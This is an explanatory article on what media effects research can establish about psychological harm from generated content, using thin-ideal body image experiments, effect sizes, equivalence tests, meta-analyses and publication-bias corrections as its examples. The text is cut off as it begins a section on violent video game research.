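# What media effects research can and cannot establish about harms from generated content

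## What a claim of psychological harm says, and how effects are measured

Media effects research studies how exposure to media changes what people think, feel or do. One of its most studied topics is body image, meaning how people see and feel about their own bodies. For decades, psychologists have shown people, most of them young women, pictures of the thin ideal (the very slender female body that media present as the standard of beauty) and asked them afterwards how they felt. Generative AI can now produce such pictures and also hold conversations, and the question is how much this method can establish about harm from either.

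In one recent experiment, *Filtering Trust* (2026), 296 women who regularly use social media rated their own bodies before and after looking at ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female content creators. Their ratings fell on both questionnaires, and a drop at least that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand if nothing had really changed. Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) summarized the result by saying that even when people know a picture is AI, it "still hurts their body satisfaction."

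The experiment established only that women rated their bodies lower after seeing the pictures than before. It left open whether the pictures caused the drop, along with almost everything people mean by "harm".

Generated content means images, video, audio or text that an AI model produces or substantially alters. Influencers who do not exist are only one form of it. Pictures of other people are the form closest to old magazine photographs. Another form is altered pictures of oneself. The Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a slimmer version of themselves and got a recognisable likeness, without the garbled text or extra fingers that might have shown it was generated. Conversation is also a form of generated content, and a person who talks to a chatbot about their looks or mood may see no picture at all.

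For any of these, "it causes psychological harm" can mean at least five things, and each generally needs more evidence than the one before.

1. Exposure shifts a momentary rating. A woman marks her body lower after the pictures than she would have without them.
2. The shift lasts. She still marks it lower next month.
3. It leads to a disorder or to harmful behaviour. She starts skipping meals, say, or develops bulimia.
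4. It harmed this particular person. Lawyers call this specific causation, as opposed to general causation, which is about whether the exposure can cause such harm at all.
5. It explains a trend in a population. Eating disorders became more common because of this content, and would not have done so without it.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. *Role of body dissatisfaction in the onset and maintenance of eating pathology*, a review, found consistent support for lasting body dissatisfaction as a risk factor for eating pathology, by way of dieting and low mood. But a drop in satisfaction measured just after someone views ten pictures may fade within hours, and the review does not show whether it does. Trends are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that other things change at the same time. In the same article, Axios attributes the current pursuit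 of thinness partly to the boom in GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, which could lower body satisfaction without any AI involvement.

The order also reflects how hard each claim is to establish more than whether one claim implies another. For example, a chatbot could badly harm one user while the average user in a trial felt no different.

### What the comparison is with

If pictures lowered a woman's rating, she gave a lower rating than she would have given had she never seen them. Nobody can observe both ratings, so experimenters randomly assign people to see either the pictures or something else. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then differ only in what they saw. The group that sees something else, often travel photographs in body-image research, is the control condition.

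The influencer experiment randomly assigned whether women were told that AI had helped make the pictures, but all of them saw AI-generated pictures. The design therefore supports conclusions about the effect of being told. The drop in body ratings is a simple before-and-after comparison, and ratings can drift between two askings for unrelated reasons. In *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Anvari and Lakens had 775 people fill in a standard mood questionnaire twice, two or five days apart. Among those who said their positive feelings had not changed, positive mood scores still fell by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Among those who reported no change in negative feelings, negative mood scores fell by 0.11 points. Other researchers have also found that people's first reports of their own feelings tend to run high. The pictures may still have lowered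 body ratings, but without a control group nobody can tell how much of the drop they caused.

Early work on chatbot conversation has the same gap. In *Exploring Body Image Awareness With a Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agent*, 15 young adults filled in a body-satisfaction questionnaire before and after talking with a chatbot. Ten scored higher afterwards, four lower and one the same. The average rise was under two points on a scale with a maximum of 90. The chatbot may have caused this small improvement, but so may thinking about the subject or answering the same questions twice.

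Other studies do not randomly assign participants. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* sorted 302 children in Mexico by their exposure to generative AI. The low-exposure group averaged 3.0 for body satisfaction and the high-exposure group 2.1. This association could arise because exposure lowers body satisfaction, or because children who dislike how they look have more reason to try a tool that redraws them.

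### What the questions ask

A state measure records how a person feels at the moment, while a trait measure records how they usually feel. The standard state measure of body image is the Body Image States Scale. Its six items begin "Right now, I feel" and are rated on nine-point scales, for example from extremely dissatisfied to extremely satisfied with one's physical appearance. *#ForYou?*, an experiment with pro-anorexia TikTok videos, used it. The eight-item Body Shape Questionnaire, a trait measure, covers the past four weeks, so it can't detect a change within one laboratory session. The Body Image States Scale can do that, but a single use of it can't show that a change lasted.

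In practice, state and trait measures overlap. For *Translation and Validation of a State-Measure of Body Image Satisfaction* (2021), Bardi, Arnaud and colleagues gave a French version of the state scale to 312 female students, and 78 of them answered it again two weeks later. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Much of a "right now" score is therefore the person's usual level, which is a good reason to take a rating before the pictures as well as after. *Do women with greater trait body dissatisfaction experience body dissatisfaction states* (2018) found that the average of people's momentary ratings and their trait score each predicted eating pathology separately. But an average over many moments is a much better guide to someone's life than a single rating at the end of an experiment.

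### How big is the difference?

Since studies use different scales, researchers convert the gap between groups into a standardised effect size, usually Cohen's d:

d = (average of exposed group − average of control group) / SD

SD is the pooled standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a person's score and their group's average. A related measure, g, corrects for small samples. When the outcome is body satisfaction, a negative d means the exposed group felt worse about their bodies.

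Suppose a control group averages 5.50 on a nine-point scale, the exposed group averages 5.05, and the SD is 1.5. The gap is 0.45 points, and 0.45 / 1.5 = 0.3, so the average exposed person scores 0.3 standard deviations lower. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, two more figures follow, with Φ standing for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point:

- The two groups' scores overlap by 2Φ(−0.3/2), or about 88%.
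- A randomly chosen exposed person scores below a randomly chosen unexposed person Φ(0.3/√2) of the time, or about 58%. A coin toss would give 50%.

These conversions assume that scores follow a bell curve. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, simulated thousands of pairs of samples and found that d held up well when scores were lopsided or more spread out in one group, but the percentages derived from it could be badly wrong. Scores on symptom questionnaires are often lopsided because most healthy people score near the bottom.

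*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* points out that the usual labels for judging an effect such as 0.3 (0.2 small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large) are arbitrary, and that a reliable cut in suicides would matter a great deal even at d = 0.1. The textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* puts most effective educational and therapeutic interventions at no more than 0.3 or 0.4. Daniël Lakens, a methodologist at Eindhoven, gives 0.43 as the median for published effects in psychology in his online chapter *Effect Sizes*, and about 2 for the height difference between young Dutch men and women. The gap between the Mexican children with low and high exposure works out at about 1.4. That is so far outside the usual range for a psychological influence that it is evidence against the pictures alone having caused the gap.

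An effect of d = 0.3 doesn't show who was affected. Every exposed woman in the worked example might have dropped by 0.45 points, or one in five might have dropped by 2.25 points while the rest didn't change. Both give the same gap between averages. The 58% is therefore not the share of women who were harmed. As Lakens notes, the effect on any one person might be larger, smaller, absent or in the opposite direction.

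### Too small to matter, or too uncertain to tell

Every estimate from a sample has a margin of error, which researchers report as a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies; loosely, it is the range of effects compatible with the data. More participants make the interval narrower, and with enough of them almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Lakens gives the example of an experiment in which Facebook hid some of the positive posts in users' feeds. Those users then wrote slightly more negative words (p = 0.007), but the effect size was d = 0.001. At that size, a random person from the affected group would use more negative words than a random person from the other group 50.03% of the time.

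Researchers need to set a smallest effect of interest in advance, the size below which an effect would not matter in practice. Medicine has long used such thresholds. *Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) cites 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, the point at which patients with lower back pain say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal". Anvari and Lakens applied the same idea to mood by giving people a questionnaire twice. The second time, they also asked whether people felt more or less positive, and more or less negative, than the first time. Those who answered "a little" differed from those who answered "the same" by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the five-point scale. Anvari and Lakens warn against copying these numbers into other studies, but anyone running a body-image experiment could add the same question.

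Whether people notice a change is one standard among several. A change too small to notice might still matter if it happened every day, or it might wear off as people got used to the pictures. Anvari et al., in *Not all effects are indispensable*, argue that anyone who calls an effect important or unimportant should state such mechanisms so that others can test them.

With a smallest effect of interest in hand, an equivalence test can show that an effect is smaller than that. A non-significant result cannot. In Lakens's chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, one group averages 4.55 for positive mood and another 4.87, a difference of −0.32, and the researchers care only about differences beyond 0.5 in either direction. With 15 people per group the difference is not significant (p = 0.42), and it is tempting to write that mood did not differ. But the 90% interval runs from −0.99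 to 0.35. Zero is in there and so are differences well past −0.5, so the result is inconclusive. The equivalence test is a pair of one-sided tests, one against each limit, and with 15 per group the test against −0.5 fails (p = 0.33). With 200 people per group and the same averages, the standard error shrinks to 0.108, and the two tests come out like this:

- against −0.5: (−0.32 + 0.5) / 0.108 = 1.67, p = 0.048
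- against +0.5: (−0.32 − 0.5) / 0.108 = −7.6, p < 0.001

Both tests are significant, so the researchers can reject any difference they consider large enough to matter. They can also reject a difference of zero, so the effect is real but negligible by their standard.

Studies need many participants to rule out small effects. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calculates that, for an 80% chance of excluding effects beyond d = ±0.3 when the true effect is zero, a study needs 191 people per group. It needs 429 per group for ±0.2 and 1,713 for ±0.1. Fifty per group is enough only for about ±0.6, so an experiment of that size that "finds no effect" is still compatible with the d = 0.3 worked through above. Likewise, the two groups' body ratings in the influencer experiment fell by amounts that did not differ significantly, but this does not show that the information made no difference.

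### Why a picture might lower a rating

Researchers propose three processes. In social comparison, people judge themselves against those they see, such as an influencer with an impossibly small waist. Internalisation happens over a longer period, as someone adopts the ideal as their own standard and then falls short of it even when no picture is present. *Thin-Ideal Internalization* draws on a decade of studies, including randomised experiments and prevention trials, to argue that it is a causal risk factor for body-image and eating disturbances. Self-objectification means viewing and monitoring one's own body as an outside observer would. The three seem to work together. When researchers followed people through daily life for *Mediators of the relationship between thin-ideal internalization and body dissatisfaction*, comparison and body monitoring accounted for much of the link between a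 person's general level of internalisation and their dissatisfaction. Brooke Bennett, whose team Axios credits with the finding on AI images, gives an explanation closest to self-objectification. She suggests that a viewer may know the woman in the picture is not real but still think that other people do not know and will expect the viewer to look like that. As body-image researchers use them, all three processes concern how a body looks. They fit altered selfies well enough, since people can also compare themselves with a slimmer version of themselves, but a chatbot's reply may contain no body at all, in which case an explanation has to start with the effects of the words.

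## What thin-ideal experiments do and what they find

Nearly all the experimental evidence on media and body image concerns pictures rather than words, and the experiments share one basic design. Participants rate their bodies, look at pictures of thin women or at something else, and rate their bodies again. Price, Pink and colleagues (2023) report a careful version in *Self-Esteem, But Not Age, Moderates the Influence of Viewing Social Media*.

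### One experiment from start to finish

Researchers usually recruit female students because they are easy to find on campus. Price and colleagues instead advertised on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, and their final sample was 690 women aged 18 to 60. They excluded anyone diagnosed with an eating disorder in the past three years. Most experimenters take a similar precaution, so their average results describe people without a recent eating disorder.

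The women signed up for an online study of "memory for images and personality". This was a cover story, meaning a false account of a study's purpose that keeps participants from working out what the researchers expect. They filled in the Body Image States Scale (the six "right now" questions on nine-point scales) and a mood questionnaire of 72 adjectives. The researchers then randomly assigned each woman to one of four sets of ten pictures from public Instagram accounts:

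- very slender women, found through hashtags such as #perfectbody
- larger women, found through hashtags such as #normalbody
- holiday scenery
- pens, erasers and other stationery

Each picture stayed on the screen for ten seconds, so the whole exposure took less than two minutes. The women in both sets of body pictures were in their twenties or thirties, wore swimwear or underwear and faced the camera against similar backgrounds. The pictures had no likes or comments. Afterwards the participants answered the body and mood questions again, then gave their height, weight and age and filled in questionnaires on self-esteem and other traits. Finally, they picked out the two pictures they had seen from a set of four. This maintained the cover story about memory and would have identified anyone who had not been looking. The researchers then explained the study's real purpose.

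The question a thin-ideal experiment answers depends on its control pictures. Pictures of stationery show how ratings change when people see nothing relevant to their bodies. Pictures of larger women in swimwear show whether thinness matters or whether any woman in a bikini would have the same effect. Holiday scenes control for the possibility that a pleasant beach changes people's mood.

Average ratings fell by 0.24 points after the thin pictures. They rose by 0.38 after the average-sized women and by 0.18 after both the scenery and the stationery. The thin-picture group differed significantly from each of the others, and the other three did not differ significantly from one another. The estimated effect of the thin pictures is therefore not 0.24 points but the gap between the groups' changes:

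- against stationery: −0.24 − 0.18 = −0.42
- against average-sized women: −0.24 − 0.38 = −0.62

A before-and-after study with the same participants would have reported a little over half of the first figure. Ratings can evidently drift up as well as down between the first and second time people are asked.

Age did not affect the results. Self-esteem did not change the effect of the thin pictures, but women with low self-esteem benefited more from seeing average-sized women than women with high self-esteem did.

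### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one weighted average. Psychologists have repeatedly done this for studies of thin-ideal pictures since 2002, and their estimates range from no effect to a fairly large one.

Groesz, Levine and Murnen (2002), in *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction*, pooled 43 effects from 25 experiments. Women had a worse body image after seeing images of thin models than after seeing images of average-sized models, plus-size models or objects. The effect was stronger for participants under 19 and for those already prone to thinking about thinness.

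Two years later Holmstrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Ferguson, Winegard and Winegard (2011), in *Who Is the Fairest One of All?*, quote her as writing that the effect of thin images is "similar to viewing images of homes and gardens—none". Her average was r = 0.08, in the direction of harm. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and for two groups of equal size it converts to d = 2r / √(1 − r²), so her average is a d of about 0.16. The average from Groesz and colleagues, r = 0.15, is a d of about 0.30. By the usual labels, Holmstrom's average falls just short of "small" and the other is a little above it, so the two averages differed less than the conclusions drawn from them.

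In *The role of the media in body image concerns among women*, Grabe, Ward and Hyde (2008) combined 141 effects from 77 studies. They found d = −0.28 for body dissatisfaction, −0.39 for internalisation of the thin ideal and −0.30 for eating behaviours and beliefs. Want's 2009 meta-analysis found r = 0.17 and also tested whether the instructions given to viewers changed the effect. Want argued that people compare themselves with models automatically, even without being told to.

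Hausenblas, Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Media Effects of Experimental Presentation of the Ideal Physique*, had stricter design criteria and included only the 33 laboratory experiments they found that took ratings before and after the pictures in both an exposed and a control group. Depression and anger rose slightly after the pictures, and self-esteem and positive mood fell slightly. Among participants at high risk of an eating disorder, the effects on depression and body dissatisfaction were moderate. Ferguson concluded from his 2013 meta-analysis of 204 studies that effects were minimal for most viewers. Both findings can be true if only a minority of viewers react.

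More recent reviews concentrate on social media. De Valle and colleagues, in *Social media, body image, and the question of causation* (2021), kept different kinds of evidence apart in four separate meta-analyses:

- Appearance-ideal images against images unrelated to appearance gave g = −0.61, from 24 experimental samples with 3,816 people.
- Appearance-ideal images against other pictures of people's appearance gave g = −0.68, from 14 samples with 2,641 people.
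- Ideal images in a more harmful setting, for example with certain comments or captions, against the same kind of image in a less harmful one gave g = −0.12, from 21 samples with 3,482 people.
- Social media use and body image over time had a correlation of −0.08, from 10 longitudinal samples with 5,177 people.

The experimental effects became smaller, though still significant, when they removed outliers.

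*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* is the broadest of the social media reviews. Upward comparison means comparing oneself with someone who seems better off, in looks or in life generally. The review pooled 118 effects from 48 articles with 7,679 participants, all from experiments that randomly assigned people to groups. The overall effect on self-evaluations and emotions was g = −0.24. The effect on body image was g = −0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to −0.22.

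| Meta-analysis | Evidence pooled | Result for body image | As d or g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groesz and colleagues | 25 experiments | r = 0.15 | −0.30 |
| Holmstrom, 2004 | thin images against others | r = 0.08 | −0.16 |
| Grabe and colleagues | 77 experiments and surveys | d = −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Want, 2009 | experiments on appearance satisfaction | r = 0.17 | −0.35 |
| Hausenblas and colleagues | 33 experiments with pre- and post-ratings | moderate in high-risk participants | not converted |
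| Ferguson, 2013 | 204 studies | minimal for most viewers | not converted |
| De Valle and colleagues | 24 experimental samples, outliers included | g = −0.61 | −0.61 |
| *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* | 48 articles, random assignment only | g = −0.31 | −0.31 |

The converted averages lie between −0.28 and −0.35, apart from Holmstrom's and de Valle's. That is about the size of the effect in the earlier worked example, in which a randomly chosen exposed person scored below an unexposed one 58% of the time. At −0.61 the figure would be 67%. Published averages tend to overstate the effect because journals favour significant results.

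### Why the averages differ

The effect of thin images depends partly on what the control group saw, so it has no single value until that comparison is specified. In the upward-comparison review, studies with neutral controls gave g = −0.27, and studies that compared "superior" people with "inferior" ones gave −0.16. This surprised the reviewers, because seeing someone worse off should make people feel better and so widen the gap. In the experiment by Price and colleagues the gap did widen, from 0.42 points against stationery to 0.62 against average-sized women. De Valle's averages also show a slightly larger gap when the controls are people, with −0.61 against unrelated images and −0.68 against other pictures of people. But the second figure has a p-value of 0.05, which implies an interval from roughly zero to about −1.4, too wide to settle the matter. Nobody has a good explanation for why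 the reviews disagree.

The size of the effect also depends on which outcome researchers measure. In the upward-comparison review, body image changed more (−0.31) than self-esteem or mental health (both −0.21) or subjective well-being (−0.19). Right after people see pictures of bodies, a question about their own body is the most likely to pick up a change. A review that averages in moods and self-esteem will therefore report a smaller effect than one that looks only at body satisfaction, even if both draw on the same experiments.

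A few extreme studies can move an average a long way. Suppose, for example, that 22 of 24 samples had an effect of −0.40 and two had an effect of −3.0. The simple average would be (22 × 0.40 + 2 × 3.0) / 24 = 0.62 in the harmful direction, though no sample had an effect close to that. De Valle's average of −0.61 includes outliers, and anyone who quotes it should add that it shrank without them. The body-image figure from the upward-comparison review, about half as large, is a safer guide to what social media experiments usually find.

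Effect size also depends on which standard deviation researchers divide by. In the experiment by Price and colleagues, the gap against stationery was 0.42 points. If women's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the earlier worked example, the effect is d = −0.28. But most women give almost the same answer twice, so the changes in their scores vary much less. The test statistic that Price and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 for those changes, and 0.42 divided by 0.8 is more than 0.5. A meta-analysis can therefore record the same result as a small effect or a medium one.

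Mixing designs is a more serious problem because it changes what the average means. Grabe and colleagues combined experiments with surveys in which women reported how much media they consumed. A University of Wisconsin–Madison news article described the result as a comparison between women who were exposed to thin-ideal images and women who weren't. That is accurate for the experiments, but the surveys, like the study of Mexican children, leave the direction of cause open. Grabe and colleagues found that some of their effects depended on study design. Their average of −0.28 is close to the averages from experiments alone, but it isn't an estimate of what the images caused.

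De Valle and colleagues avoided this by reporting the longitudinal samples separately, but the gap between −0.61 and −0.08 is easy to misread. The experiments compare people who have just seen ideal images with people who have not. The longitudinal studies relate people's overall social media use, which includes messaging friends and watching cooking videos, to their body image over time. Ideal images could have a real effect that such a crude measure of exposure mostly misses, or the effect could wear off within the hour. These averages cannot show which explanation is right, and only a few studies, such as a trial that gave girls a magazine for 15 months, followed anyone's exposure for long.

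### More pictures, smaller effects

Ferguson and colleagues read the whole literature as evidence for a very small effect, r = 0.08 to 0.17. That is below the 0.2 that some researchers, including Ferguson, treat as the minimum for practical significance, but this cutoff is a convention with the same weakness as the labels "small" and "medium". Their stronger argument is that, in the reviews by Groesz and by Holmstrom, studies with more pictures or longer exposure tended to find *smaller* effects. If the harm from thin models built up with exposure, those studies should have found effects at least as large as the others did.

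Defenders of the media explanation reply that women in these experiments have already seen thousands of such pictures, so the damage is done and a few more minutes can add little. Ferguson and colleagues answer that saturation cannot explain why surveys also find weak links, since surveys compare people who consume a lot of media with people who consume little. They estimate that media consumption and body dissatisfaction share less than 3% of their variance. Their answer is fair, but people report their own media consumption badly, and hours of use are a poor measure of what they looked at. Both problems push survey correlations towards zero whether or not the pictures do harm.

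### Two recent studies without a neutral control

Some thin-ideal experiments still have no control group, including *Does Exposure to Thin Ideal Bodies Increase Self-Disgust?* (Rabarbari, Ascione and colleagues, 2026), in which 59 healthy young women recruited at the University of Barcelona each viewed 15 photographs of thin women for ten seconds apiece. Their average body satisfaction fell from 5.82 to 5.47 on a nine-point scale, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Disgust at their own hips rose from 6.7 to 11.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, but disgust at their thighs and legs did not rise.

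Every participant saw the thin pictures, as in the experiment with AI-generated influencers, and the women also knew the study's objectives beforehand. After viewing the photographs, they rated their agreement with statements such as "This woman is thinner than me", which Rabarbari and colleagues included to strengthen the comparison. The researchers call their results upper-bound estimates of immediate reactivity and list guessing by participants and repeated measurement among the possible causes. They also tested 13 outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and seven were significant. The drop in body satisfaction is among the firmer of these (p = 0.003).

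The result of a study that told women what it was about and instructed them to compare themselves can reasonably be called an upper bound on the effect. But before-and-after studies can also underestimate an effect. In the experiment by Price and colleagues, ratings rose after neutral pictures, so a before-and-after comparison without that control group would have missed part of the effect.

*The “ideal versus real” social media posts increase female adults’ body appreciation* (2026) reports a result in the opposite direction, a small rise in body appreciation after women viewed idealised posts. The online experiment randomly assigned 265 women, average age about 21, to see either idealised posts or posts that pair an idealised image with an unedited one of the same person. Half of each group saw pictures and half videos. Body appreciation also rose after the paired posts, as the researchers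 expected.

This result has at least three possible explanations. Idealised posts may do no harm to the average young woman who has grown up with them. Body appreciation, which includes respect for what a body can do, may respond differently from satisfaction with one's looks. Or ratings may rise when people are asked a second time, as they did after stationery, in which case the idealised posts could have made the rise smaller. A fifth group looking at landscapes would have helped to choose between these explanations. The result does show that although ratings drop after idealised images on average across many experiments, they don't drop in every experiment.

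### Guessing the hypothesis

Demand characteristics are cues that let participants guess the hypothesis and answer accordingly. They are a particular worry here because participants report the outcome themselves, and most young women have already heard that fashion pictures make people feel bad about their bodies. Someone who answers six questions about her body, sees pictures of ten women in bikinis and then answers the same six questions again can easily guess what the researchers are looking for.

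Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because the cue is in the pictures. Women who see stationery between the two questionnaires have no reason to mark themselves lower. In the experiment by Price and colleagues, the whole gap of 0.42 points would appear if 42 in every 100 women in the thin-picture group guessed the purpose and marked themselves one point lower, even if nobody's feelings changed. The cover story and the memory test should have reduced that share, but we don't know by how much. Few of the other experiments seem to have done better. In the upward-comparison review's quality scores, blinding of participants was one of the two weakest items, partly because many papers included too little information about it.

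Researchers often ask participants afterwards whether they guessed the hypothesis, but this is not a very good check. In *The Good-Subject Effect*, a confederate (someone secretly working with the experimenters) told 100 people the supposed hypothesis before they began a laboratory task. The participants tended to behave in ways that confirmed it, depending partly on how they felt about the experiment and the experimenter. Questions meant to uncover suspicion may have failed to reveal what they knew.

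Two body-image studies have directly varied the cues participants receive about what a study expects. Mills, Polivy, Herman and Tiggemann (2002) reported three experiments on idealised pictures, one of which varied whether participants received explicit cues. Participants reported feeling worse after seeing thin models when they had received them, which is the best direct evidence that compliance contributes to the effect. Vahedi (2021) gave fashion magazines to some of 172 female students during what looked like a break in the session. The experimenter implied to one group what the magazines were expected to do and played it down to another, while a third group served as a control. The magazines had no consistently harmful effect on mood. This casts some doubt on the effect itself, but the study had fewer than 60 women per group and measured mood rather than body satisfaction, so it could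 easily have missed an effect of 0.3.

Grabe and colleagues regard the link between media and body dissatisfaction as robust. The variety of the evidence is one reason to doubt that participants are only giving the answers they think researchers want. Researchers have found that body satisfaction drops after people see magazine models, celebrities or strangers on Instagram, and they have found this in countries that include Australia, the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and China. In the upward-comparison review, experiments that asked people to scroll through social media found about the same effect as experiments with hand-picked pictures of enviable people, even though ordinary scrolling gives participants less of a hint about what to answer.

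Variety alone is a weaker argument than it looks, because the belief that media images damage women's confidence has spread to all of these countries too, and participants in Sydney and Amsterdam could be complying with the same well-known idea. Results that someone trying to please the experimenter would be unlikely to produce are more persuasive. In another of the experiments by Mills and colleagues, dieters who had seen idealised bodies rated their own bodies as smaller than other dieters did, and then ate more. Ferguson and colleagues describe an experiment by Trampe, Stapel and Siero in which women already unhappy with their bodies responded to pictures of thin vases as well as to pictures of beautiful women. Few participants would guess that the vases were meant to make them feel worse about their bodies. If compliance explained everything, more pictures should also produce larger effects,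 because they make the purpose more obvious. And the women in the "ideal versus real" experiment should not have felt better about their bodies after seeing idealised posts.

So compliance probably accounts for some but not all of the average drop of about 0.3 standard deviations. Nobody has measured how much. Measuring it would require an experiment with several hundred women per group that separately varied the pictures and what participants believed the study was about.

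## Why published effects run too large

Reviewers calculated an average drop of about 0.3 standard deviations mainly from experiments that researchers had written up and journals had accepted. Both steps are more likely when the result is statistically significant. This publication bias inflates an average even if every experiment was honest and well run. Any effect of participants guessing the hypothesis adds to the inflation.

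### The significance filter

In an experiment with 50 women in each group, the standard error of d (the typical distance between an experiment's estimate and the true effect) is about √(2/50) = 0.2. A positive d here means an effect in the harmful direction. An estimate is significant at the usual 5% level when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which in this experiment means above 0.39 or below −0.39.

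Now suppose the true effect is 0.15. An experiment of this size that measured the effect exactly right would count as a null result. The estimates from many such experiments would form a bell curve around 0.15, and about 11% of them would pass 0.39 in the expected direction. Their average is

average significant estimate = δ + SE × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = 1.96 − δ/SE

where δ is the true effect, SE is the standard error, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is, as before, the share of it below a given point. Here z is 1.21 and the average comes to 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.192 / 0.113 = 0.49, more than three times the true effect. The same formula gives the following for other true effects, again with 50 per group:

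| True effect | Experiments significant in the expected direction | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| 0.15 | 11% | 0.49 |
| 0.30 | 32% | 0.52 |

The last column barely changes, so someone who reads only the significant results of small experiments can hardly tell a real effect of 0.3 from no effect. Larger samples help a great deal. With a true effect of 0.15 and 200 people per group, 32% of experiments reach significance, and their estimates average 0.26. With 800 per group, 85% reach significance, and their estimates average 0.16.

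Statisticians call this exaggeration of significant results the winner's curse. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that it always grows as a study's power falls, where power is the chance of detecting the effect being studied. They also proved that when power is below 50%, the 95% confidence intervals around significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. Low power is common even in medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) reports a median power of 13% for randomised trials, and at that power a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9. Van Zwet and Cator also plotted more than a million results from medical papers published between 1976 and 2019 and found conspicuously few that fell just short of significance, whether the estimated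 effect was positive or negative.

Some null results are published. Researchers describe the strength of the filter with a selection ratio, which is how many times more likely a significant result in the expected direction is to be published than any other result. In the 0.15 example, the published experiments average 0.26 if the ratio is 5 and 0.32 if it is 10. The second average is about what the thin-ideal reviews report. That doesn't mean the true effect of thin-ideal pictures is 0.15, because a true effect of 0.3 with no filter would produce much the same average. Averaging more published studies can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

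Selection for significant results also happens within studies, before any journal editor sees the paper. A researcher might measure mood, self-esteem and body satisfaction, then report only the outcome that showed a significant effect. This and similar practices are called p-hacking.

### Correcting for the missing studies

Most corrections start from the observation that selective publication distorts small studies more than large ones. Reviewers can see this in a funnel plot, which shows each study as a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical, and the most precise studies at the top. Without selective publication, the dots form a symmetrical funnel, because small studies scatter widely in both directions. When small null studies go unpublished, the bottom corner where they should appear is empty. Trim-and-fill adds mirror images of the unmatched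 dots and recalculates the average.

Regression methods draw a line through the dots instead. One of the most common, PEESE, fits

d_i = b₀ + b₁ × SE_i² + error_i

where d_i is the effect in study i and SE_i its standard error, and precise studies count for more. The intercept b₀ is the effect the line predicts for a study with no standard error at all, which would be infinitely large and so immune to the filter. A sister method, PET, uses SE_i without squaring it.

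Researchers need both PET and PEESE because which one is more accurate can depend on whether there is a real effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.15, and three published experiments with 50, 200 and 800 people per group each report the average significant estimate for their size: 0.49, 0.26 and 0.16. Their simple average is 0.30, while PEESE gives 0.15 and PET gives 0.06. If the true effect were zero and the same filter for significance applied, PET would correctly give zero and PEESE would give 0.10. The usual rule is therefore to run PET first and switch to PEESE only if the PET estimate is significant. With few studies, the PET estimate will often not be significant even when there is a small real effect, and the rule then gives an estimate near zero.

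These methods can also fail when nearly all the experiments have about 50 people per group, because the line then has to run from a standard error of 0.2 down to zero with no data in between. The methods also assume that small studies differ from large ones only because of the filter. A small laboratory experiment might hold people's attention better than a large online one and so have a bigger real effect, and the regression would subtract that difference as if it were bias. The checks also raise false alarms. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) examined 27 effects from Many Labs 2, a project that reported its replications whatever they found, and three of the 27 still showed signs of publication bias.

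Selection models account for the publication filter directly by estimating both the true effect and the odds of publishing a null result from the same set of studies. Their estimates can differ a lot from those of the regressions. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), a selection model's estimate was much closer than PEESE's to the uncorrected average of −0.140. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) describes a newer approach, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages over many models of the bias instead of relying on one. The paper also repeats advice to use selection models to see how much the estimate changes under different assumptions, and not to rely on them for a single corrected number.

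A more modest option is to assume a selection ratio and work out what follows. In the extreme case, where null results almost never appear, a reviewer can discard every significant study and average the rest. In the 0.15 example, this gives 0.11, which is slightly too low but close enough to be a useful lower bound.

Large replications can test corrections for publication bias. Kvarven and colleagues found 15 psychology topics that had both a meta-analysis and a preregistered replication by many laboratories. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* that the meta-analysis gave the significantly larger effect in 12 of the 15, and that its estimate was nearly three times as large on average. Trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and a selection model did not meaningfully close the gap. Li and colleagues suggest this is because each method must estimate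 the strength of the bias from the same few studies it is correcting. When they assumed that strength in advance, their forecasts of two large replications with infants overestimated the effects by less, but the intervals still missed too many of the results.

Publication bias may not fully explain why meta-analyses report larger effects than replications. Mathur and VanderWeele examined many meta-analyses in medicine and psychology and found that the bias was generally mild, except in developmental psychology. Meta-analyses also cover a wide range of populations and procedures, while replication projects often use a single protocol that may not suit every effect. The size of the gap also varies. For infants' preference for the sing-song speech adults use with babies, the meta-analysis found an effect size of 0.67, and a joint study by 67 laboratories found 0.35, a little over half as large.

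If the thin-ideal average shrank by the same proportion, it would fall from 0.3 to about 0.16. If it shrank to a third of its size, it would fall to 0.1, and a randomly chosen woman who had seen the pictures would score lower than one who had not about 53% of the time. Neither reduction comes from body-image research, so both are only plausible adjustments. Still, 0.3 seems closer to the top of the likely range than to the middle.

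### What happened with violent video games

Researchers have argued over these corrections most fully in a neighbouring field, the study of whether violent video games make people aggressive. The experiments resemble thin-ideal ones. Students briefly play a violent or non-violent game and then get a chance to act aggressively, for example towards someone who has provoked them.

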